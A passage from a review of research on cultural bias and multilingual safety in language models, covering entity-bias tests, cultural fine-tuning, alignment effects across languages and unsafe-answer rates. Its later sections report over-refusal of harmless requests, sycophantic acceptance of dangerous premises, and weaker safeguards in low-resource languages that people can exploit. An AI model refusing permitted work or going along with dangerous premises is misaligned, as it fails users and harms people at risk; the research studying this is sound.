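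Tokenisation, which cuts text into the units a model works with, makes this worse. It turns very common words into single units, so the model starts from the same unit whether the word is a town's name or an adjective. Accuracy was lowest for such names, and it was lower in models with very large Arabic vocabularies. Simply adding more Arabic words to the vocabulary could therefore make the problem worse.

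This account fits the extraction errors well, but it fits the choice of food and drink less well because the models had high bias scores there in English too.

*Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to nine Asian languages, with 19,530 entities and four newer models. Scores were mostly 30 to 40%, so the models more often gave the Asian entity the higher probability. But scores were again barely lower in sentences that called for an Asian entity than in neutral ones. These scores are not strictly comparable with those for Arabic, because *Camellia* multiplies the probabilities of the units in a name while the original test averaged them, and the two methods treat long names differently.

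The other *Camellia* results don't show a general Western lean. Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the best scores for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western entities with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian ones with positive sentiment. In extraction, the models mostly did better on Asian entities than on Western ones, with a 19-point gap for Qwen in Japanese, but Llama and Qwen did about 14 points worse on Vietnamese entities than on Western ones.

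### Training on surveys, situations and word associations

Prompts can shift a model's answers only so far, so researchers have also tried further training. The obvious training data are the survey answers themselves. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, compared them with two kinds of descriptive text:

1. They chose ten cultures, each defined by a language and one or two countries, such as Arabic with Iraq and Jordan.
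2. For each culture they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and left the original model unchanged.
3. They trained on WVS answers, on Wikipedia articles about the culture, on NormAd (short everyday situations with the local norm), or on combinations of these.
4. They had every adapter judge whether texts from each of the ten cultures were offensive, and compared the verdicts with human labels. The test has 68,607 texts.

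If training has taught each adapter something specific, the Korean adapter should do best on the Korean texts, the Turkish one on the Turkish texts, and so on. Let $M_{ij}$ be the F1 score of culture $i$'s adapter on culture $j$'s texts. The distinctiveness score is

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{M_{ii}}{\max_j M_{ji}}$$

If the Korean adapter gets 36 on the Korean texts and the best of the ten adapters gets 40, Korean contributes 0.9 to the score. A score of 1 means that no adapter beats a culture's own on that culture's texts.

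| Model | Training data | Distinctiveness | Offensiveness (F1) | General knowledge (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey | 0.76 | 29.61 | 42.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey + NormAd | 0.89 | 40.94 | 50.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey + Wikipedia + NormAd | 0.76 | 38.21 | 52.61 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey | 0.81 | 39.22 | 45.31 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey + NormAd | 0.83 | 40.01 | 55.19 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey + Wikipedia + NormAd | 0.73 | 37.90 | 64.94 |
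| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey | 0.92 | 48.05 | 68.32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey + NormAd | 0.94 | 47.67 | 67.51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Survey + Wikipedia + NormAd | 0.86 | 44.13 | 67.33 |

Adding NormAd to the survey made Llama's adapters much more distinct and much better at judging offensiveness. Gemma and Qwen changed little on either measure, though Gemma's general knowledge score rose by about ten points. Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that descriptive text consistently makes the adapters more distinct, but their figures support this only for NormAd. Adding only Wikipedia to the survey made Gemma's and Qwen's adapters slightly less distinct, and combining all three sources never made any model's adapters more distinct than the survey alone did.

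The distinctiveness score also has a flaw. If all ten adapters were identical, they would tie on every test, and $D$ would be 1. So Qwen's high scores could mean that its adapters are well specialised or that they hardly differ.

Some of the benefit of training had little to do with culture. Survey training raised the average offensiveness score of Llama's base version, which has had no instruction training, from 23.8 to 27.2, while its share of unusable answers fell from 20% to 15%. The model may mostly have learned to answer in the required form.

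In *ALIGN*, Liu, Shrestha and Huang (2026) trained models on word associations, which contain no opinions. In a word association test, people see a word and give the first words that come to mind. *From Word to World* (Dai, 2025) had already used such tests to measure and reduce cultural bias. *ALIGN* took associations from native speakers in the United States and China and used supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to give similar ones. It then tested the models on both associations and WVS questions.

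Precision@5, the share of a model's top five associations that people also gave, rose by 16 to 20% in English and by 43 to 165% in Mandarin. These gains are relative, so they look large when the starting point is low. On the 50 survey questions that divide Americans and Chinese most, Qwen's alignment with the Chinese answers rose from 13 to 25. This is more interesting than a similar gain from survey training, because the model could not have learned the answers from its training data. With only two countries tested, it is too early to call the method general.

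Both of these methods treat a culture as one unit. In *CuMA*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) address conflicts between groups. If two groups' answers pull a model's weights in opposite directions, the model may end up with an average that represents neither group. They call this mean collapse, and try to prevent it by giving different groups different adapters within one model.

*CuMA* turns a person's profile into a short description, such as "A 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". A separate language model, which stays unchanged during training, converts the description into a list of numbers that is similar for similar people. A router then uses the list to select which adapters process the input. Training on conflicting answers therefore changes different weights, and the model can use the adapters of similar people for a kind of person it has not seen before.

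Sun and colleagues tested the method on WorldValuesBench, which is based on the WVS, and on PRISM and Community Alignment, two collections of people's preferences between model answers. It outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and a version that chose adapters by the meaning of the input alone, so information about the user did help. The drawback is that the system must be given a user's age, country and religion, or infer them.

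### The cost of a better average

*Aligned but Flattened* examines what survey training does to the variety of a model's answers. The researchers fine-tuned six small open models on WVS answers from 14 countries. They then had each model answer 31 questions as 80 different people per country. They measured alignment with the same soft score that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, which gives partial credit for near misses. For diversity they compared the model's answers with each other:

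$$\text{diversity} = \text{average of } \left(1 - \text{soft score between two personas from different countries}\right)$$

Fine-tuning improved alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but reduced the diversity of their answers. Diversity scores ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before fine-tuning and fell below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. In the most extreme case, Gemma 2 fell from 17.5 to 0.5, so it gave nearly the same answers regardless of whom it was simulating. The real respondents used an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the fine-tuned models used between 1.06 and 1.71.

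When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "somewhat", while nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "not very much" every time. The paper suggests that this option is a safe middle choice, close to most people's answers. That explanation can't be right as it stands, because when more than half of people choose one option, no other option is closer to people's answers on average. The models would have scored better by always choosing "somewhat".

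Two features of the test probably make the flattening look worse than it is. First, the researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so a model that had learned perfectly that 55% of a group say yes and 45% say no would still answer yes every time. Second, a model that answered at random would score high on diversity, so some of what fine-tuning removed may have been noise. Neither fully explains the drop, because the researchers tested the models the same way before and after training, and random answers would not account for a diversity near zero.

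The average can also hide harm to particular groups. Three of the six models improved after training for the worst-served group of Nigerians, but Qwen2.5's alignment with that group fell from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left American and Australian answers out of the training data, all six models did worse for this group. Removing Western data is evidently not enough to make a model fit other people better. The study covers only supervised fine-tuning, and preference tuning may have different effects.

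Even a perfect national average would describe some countries poorly, because customs vary by region. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked people in five regions of India about everyday customs, and all five regions agreed on only 39.4% of the questions. Eight models answered between 13.4% and 20.9% of the region-specific questions correctly. They picked Central and North India 30 to 40% more often than expected.

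Even without cultural fine-tuning, models also make cultures look too similar. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 language–culture pairs and had models such as GPT-4o and Gemini write morals too. The models' morals were close in meaning to the human ones, and human judges preferred them. But they varied much less between languages and kept to a narrower set of widely shared values. A developer who relies on users' ratings of single answers would miss this loss of variety, because it only becomes visible across many answers.

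*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports a similar result for 150 everyday situations. Prompting in the local language recovered 22% to 69% of the missing variation between societies, depending on the model.

However, more variation between languages does not always show cultural understanding. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write stories and news items about 18 occupations in English, French and Chinese. They picked out cultural markers, such as apple pie or an abacus, and trained a classifier to predict the language each marker came from. Its accuracy was 0.991 on the original words, compared with 0.333 for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 0.721 when they translated the markers into English, and to 0.558 when they also hid the names.

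So most, but not all, of the difference between the three languages was in wording and names. The markers also appeared in only 6.6% of the texts. This result suggests that tests like CAMeL, which score only the entity, could miss bias in the rest of the text. A model could learn to write "coffee" instead of "whisky" and still tell the same story about a poor and modest family.

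## How alignment and safety training carry over to other languages and countries

Tests on a finished model can't show which stage of training introduced a bias, so in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) tested models before and after each stage. The nine models, all since replaced, were the base versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, four chat models built from them, and three intermediate versions with supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning.

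### Dialects, languages and opinions

The first test used transcripts of a word-guessing game played in English by Americans, Indians and Nigerians. One player hints at a secret word without using forbidden words. The model reads the transcript up to the point where the human partner guessed correctly, then guesses the word.

Before fine-tuning, the Llama model guessed about 5% of the words correctly and the Mistral model about 8%, and accuracy differed by only about one point between dialects. Supervised fine-tuning raised the accuracy of OpenChat, one of the Mistral versions, by 36.3 points for American games, 27.9 for Nigerian games and 20.3 for Indian games. The largest gap between dialects after training was 17.1 points. Preference tuning had a much smaller effect.

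The one-point gap before fine-tuning is weak evidence that the base models understood the dialects equally well, because when a model gets more than 90% of the games wrong, its scores on the dialects have little room to differ. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to play the game and so revealed a difference that already existed after pretraining.

Training aimed at English helped in other languages more than one might expect. On multiple-choice reading questions in nine languages, the chat models improved in most languages and got significantly worse in none. When the models had to pick an answer out of a passage, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine.

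Ryan and colleagues trace this difference to the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, mostly in conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Zephyr's data were 99.9% English. The Bengali results fit this explanation. Tülu's 1.3 million examples included 71 in Bengali and Zephyr's included none, and all four chat models got worse at picking out answers in Bengali. But the researchers did not test the explanation by varying the data, so other differences between the models could also contribute.

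For opinions, they used 245 questions from international surveys that people in seven countries had answered. If $P$ is the model's distribution over the answer options and $Q_c$ is that of country $c$, the agreement between them is

$$A_c = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_{c,i}\log_2\frac{Q_{c,i}}{M_i}, \qquad M_i = \frac{P_i+Q_{c,i}}{2}$$

The score is 1 when the two distributions are identical and 0 when they share no option. The researchers then compared agreement with the United States to agreement with each other country. In Llama 2, the American lead over Jordan grew from 0.3 points before alignment to 4.5 after it, and the lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1. Nigeria went from 2.5 points ahead of the United States to 3.5 points behind. The other models shifted similarly, but none moved clearly towards the United States relative to Brazil, Germany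 or Australia.

These shifts are small, and a growing American lead doesn't show whether a model moved towards Americans or away from Nigerians. Chat models also tend to put most of their probability on one option, so the baseline problem with survey scores applies here too.

Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Ryan and colleagues had Starling's reward model score 181 countries as answers to 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag. It ranked the United States above 99.4% of the others. For countries covered by Gallup polls of Americans, its ranking correlated at 0.926 with Americans' own ranking in 2017.

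The chat model trained with these scores did not end up with the same ranking of countries. Its ranking stayed close to that of the Mistral base model, probably because preference tuning included few questions of this kind, so the reward model's scores for countries hardly affected training. The same reward model could do more harm to a model tuned on more of them.

### Japan and the word "Western"

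A second before-and-after comparison complicates the finding of a Western lean. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 cultural questions that name no place, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. They told eight models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose a place and answer briefly.

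The models chose a country where the language of the question is official in 43% to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Among other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States most often, and Gemini 2.5 Flash named both equally often. In 10,560 answers to English questions, the models named Japan 2,893 times, nearly as often as all the countries where English is official put together.

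To find out where this comes from, the researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of open models, in English only. The tuned versions of most models named more countries than the base versions but concentrated their answers more heavily on the United States and Japan. The OLMo models allow a finer comparison because their developers publish a version from every training stage. This comparison uses entropy, scaled from 0, when a model always names the same place, to 1, when it names all places equally often.

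| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the narrowing, and later training undid little of it. This agrees with the dialect results, where preference tuning also had less effect. It is also consistent with the evidence that pretraining text carries cultural bias, since fine-tuning can only favour associations that a model already has. Base models needed a differently worded prompt, and their output tends to be more erratic, which could account for some of their variety.

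Other recent tests differ on which country models favor most. *DiSCo* (2026) had six models choose among 12 cultures without any information about the user. The models chose Britain 18.2% of the time and the United States 17.0%, compared with the 8.3% each culture would get from an even split. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (2026) measured how often a model changes its answer when the user adds a country of origin. If the answer rarely changes, the model's default may already suit that country. By this measure, the United States was not the closest country to any model's default, though the estimates are imprecise.

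Models also pick Japan as an example, so "Western" is too narrow a description of the places they pick. But this doesn't show that the models reflect Japanese values. English-language writing about "culture" may dwell on Japan because it seems distinctive to outsiders, so a model that reflects a Western point of view could name Japan for the same reason. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found a pull towards Japan's survey values, which is better evidence against the label "Western".

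### Counting unsafe answers

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and respond carefully to people at risk. Researchers usually test whether it carries over by putting the same prompts to a model in several languages and counting the unsafe answers. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *All Languages Matter*, did this early on:

1. They collected 200 prompts for each of 14 safety issues, such as crime, insults and mental health. Most came from a Chinese test set, from which they removed prompts tied to China.
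2. Professional translators corrected machine translations into the other languages, and adapted prompts that would not be harmful in the target culture.
3. Four models answered the prompts.
4. The researchers translated the answers into English and had ChatGPT judge whether each was safe.

The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers. Two languages are missing for LLaMA-2 because it did not support them. Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the table.

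| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM-2 | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 6.0 |
| Chinese | 8.1 | 21.6 | 26.5 | 10.6 |
| Spanish | 8.5 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |
| Arabic | 9.2 | 17.4 | – | 56.6 |
| Russian | 12.5 | 14.1 | 17.7 | 16.7 |
| French | 13.7 | 15.4 | 16.8 | 9.4 |
| German | 14.7 | 16.4 | 18.0 | 11.7 |
| Hindi | 18.3 | 17.0 | 36.5 | 63.2 |
| Japanese | 21.0 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 39.8 |
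| Bengali | 37.4 | 21.9 | – | 81.6 |

ChatGPT's average outside English was 15.9%. Every model did worst in Bengali, Hindi or Japanese, but ChatGPT also did much worse in German and French than in English, even though both have plenty of text online.

Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge in 88.5% of a sample of 1,400 cases, and an error rate of 11.5% is large compared with these differences. The judge marked only 1.0% of ChatGPT's English answers unsafe, so it can't have wrongly flagged many of them. If it wrongly flagged more of the clumsy translations, the true gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

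Few researchers have looked at the gap. A review by Yong and colleagues of safety papers from 2020 to 2024 found that even non-English languages with abundant text get minimal attention, and that researchers rarely study them on their own. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites the review for the figure that over 90% of the literature ignores languages other than English entirely. Datasets are somewhat less one-sided. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

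The gap had not closed by August 2026, when Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*. They found that safeguards were consistently weaker in low-resource languages and that there were particularly few tests for African ones. One study they cite found that a model writing in Hausa, a West African language, recommended toxic local products as safe. People can also exploit these weaknesses to evade safeguards. Some of the evidence comes from models as old as GPT-3.5, so the review is better evidence that the problem persists than of how large it is now.

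### What safety training costs the user

Models can also over-refuse, which means turning down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested whether over-refusal affects speakers of some languages more than others.

They compared each of four open models with a copy whose refusals had been disabled. Both versions answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions in six languages, and GPT-5 mini judged which answer was more helpful. The safety cost in language $L$ is the share of comparisons that the copy wins:

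$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{copy without refusals preferred}\mid L)$$

Both versions of the model should be about equally capable in Thai, for example, so comparing them separates the effect of safety training from the model's general weakness in the language.

Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English, and many of those languages also gained less protection from it. Chinese speakers got about as much protection as English speakers but still lost more helpfulness with most of the models. Outright refusals explain only part of this. When both versions answered, the judge often preferred the copy's answer because it was more usable or complete.

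Qwen3 was the exception: English had the highest cost, apparently because the safety training hardly took effect in the other languages. The researchers then trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one and ordinary instructions for the other. The cost was 57.9% in English and averaged 41.6% in four other languages. This matches the pattern in the larger Qwen3, which supports their method. But it fits poorly with their conclusion that the cost is consistently higher for non-English speakers, since English had the highest cost in the only experiment where they controlled the training data.

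### When a model only looks safe

*The Language Barrier* (2024) found that models give less relevant answers in low-resource languages. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that safety tests in these languages can mistake basic failures of grammar for safety. For example, a model that replies to every request with nonsense has an unsafe-answer rate of zero. The 2026 paper adds that tests which only look for refusals miss cases where the model goes along with a user's dangerous premise.

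Choi and colleagues wrote harmful requests that fit local conditions in ten countries, using one language for each. Some involve fraud with *jeonse*, the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. A judge model sorted the answers into unsafe answers, proper refusals, and irrelevant or incoherent replies.

Among the 27 models tested that were made for particular countries, those with fewer unsafe answers tended to have more irrelevant ones (a correlation of −0.81). This is partly built into the measure, because the shares of unsafe answers, irrelevant answers and proper refusals add up to 100%. But four of the seven such models with unsafe rates below 35% gave irrelevant answers more often than they properly refused. The French–English model CroissantLLM had an unsafe rate of only 8.0%, but it scored close to chance on a general knowledge test. The large international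 models almost never gave irrelevant answers, so a low unsafe rate for one of them does mean that it refused.

A second set of prompts tests cultural sensitivity. Each is an ordinary request with a hidden local taboo, such as a plan in Turkey that involves throwing away bread. The score is the percentage of relevant answers that point out the problem.

| Model | Unsafe answers | Cultural sensitivity |
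|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8 | 68.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1 | 60.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4 | 76.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1 | 64.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0 | 63.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2 | 42.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0 | 11.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

The rates of unsafe answers are far higher than in ordinary use because the researchers kept only prompts that had already drawn unsafe answers from other models. Across all ten models, the safer ones were also more culturally sensitive, but this correlation comes mostly from the three open models. Among the other seven, it is weak and not significant. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected the most taboos but still gave unsafe answers to 43.4% of the harmful requests.

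Averaged over the models, unsafe answers were least common for the United States (34.5%) and most common for the United Arab Emirates (57.0%). Sensitivity was highest for the United States (69.5%) and lowest for India (37.7%). Because the test used one language per country, its results can't separate the effect of language from that of country. Lack of knowledge explains only part of the models' trouble with taboos. They recognised the problem 83.2% of the time when asked about the planned act directly, but 49.9% of the time when the act was a detail in a larger task.

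### Safety training in one language or several

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt. Wang and colleagues told ChatGPT to think in English and then answer in the user's language, which cut unsafe answers outside English by 42%. Another option is to train the model in more languages, but an early study, *The Language Barrier*, found that safety training on low-resource languages brought little or no improvement.

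Krasnodębska and colleagues tested it again in 12 European languages. They took two Llama 3.1 models that others had modified to stop refusing requests, and trained them on pairs of answers to harmful requests, with a refusal always marked as better. They varied the mix of languages. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers, averaged separately over six languages with more text (such as German) and six with less (such as Slovenian).

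| Training data | Examples | 8B, more text | 8B, less text | 70B, more text | 70B, less text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
| Six languages with more text | 17,334 | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| All but English | 31,779 | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

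For the larger model, training on a balanced mix of all 12 languages was clearly best. Its unsafe rate in Slovenian was 1.47% after that training and 19.80% after training in English alone. The smaller model did better with English alone, with an average unsafe rate across the 12 languages of 2.52%, compared with 3.52% for the balanced mix. This contradicts the researchers' statement that the balanced mix had the lowest rates for both models.

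English-only training carried over surprisingly well in both models, considering they started at around 60 to 70%. The test may have been easy, since its prompts came from the same process as the training prompts. The full mix also had twelve times as many examples as the English set, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of more languages from that of more data. Because every preferred answer was a refusal, the models could have learned to refuse too much. The researchers tested the models on general knowledge and simple writing tasks, but not on harmless questions that sound dangerous, which would reveal over-refusal.

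*MPO* (2025) uses English as a reference and measures how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. It finds that this margin is smaller in languages with less text. Training then brings the margin in those languages closer to the margin in the model's strongest language. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, this works better than standard preference tuning. They also report that in Hindi, 40,000 carefully filtered translated examples did at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

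### Harms that depend on the place

Translating harmful prompts can't add harms that were absent from the original language. Some harms, such as instructions for robbing a bank, are recognised almost everywhere, while others depend on local history, law or custom. In work presented at EMNLP 2024, Aakanksha and colleagues collected harmful prompts from speakers of eight languages and labelled each as "global" or "local". According to Krasnodębska and colleagues, Aakanksha's team then compared supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, using different proportions of safety examples.

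Wang and colleagues had instead removed culture-specific prompts so that their test would be the same everywhere. That makes languages easier to compare, but a model can then pass in Korean without being tested on *jeonse* (rental deposit) fraud. Local data seem to help. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a content filter for Singapore that outperformed commercial filters. It was trained on local categories of harm and on the city's mixture of English with other languages, and adding naively translated data made it worse.

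Choi and colleagues include blasphemy laws and laws against insulting a monarch among their cultural sensitivities, and give a model credit for pointing them out. Such a warning is useful to someone who might be arrested. But a developer who trained the model to refuse these topics would be enforcing the law on people who may oppose it. More data, such as a survey average for the country, would not settle whether the developer should do that.
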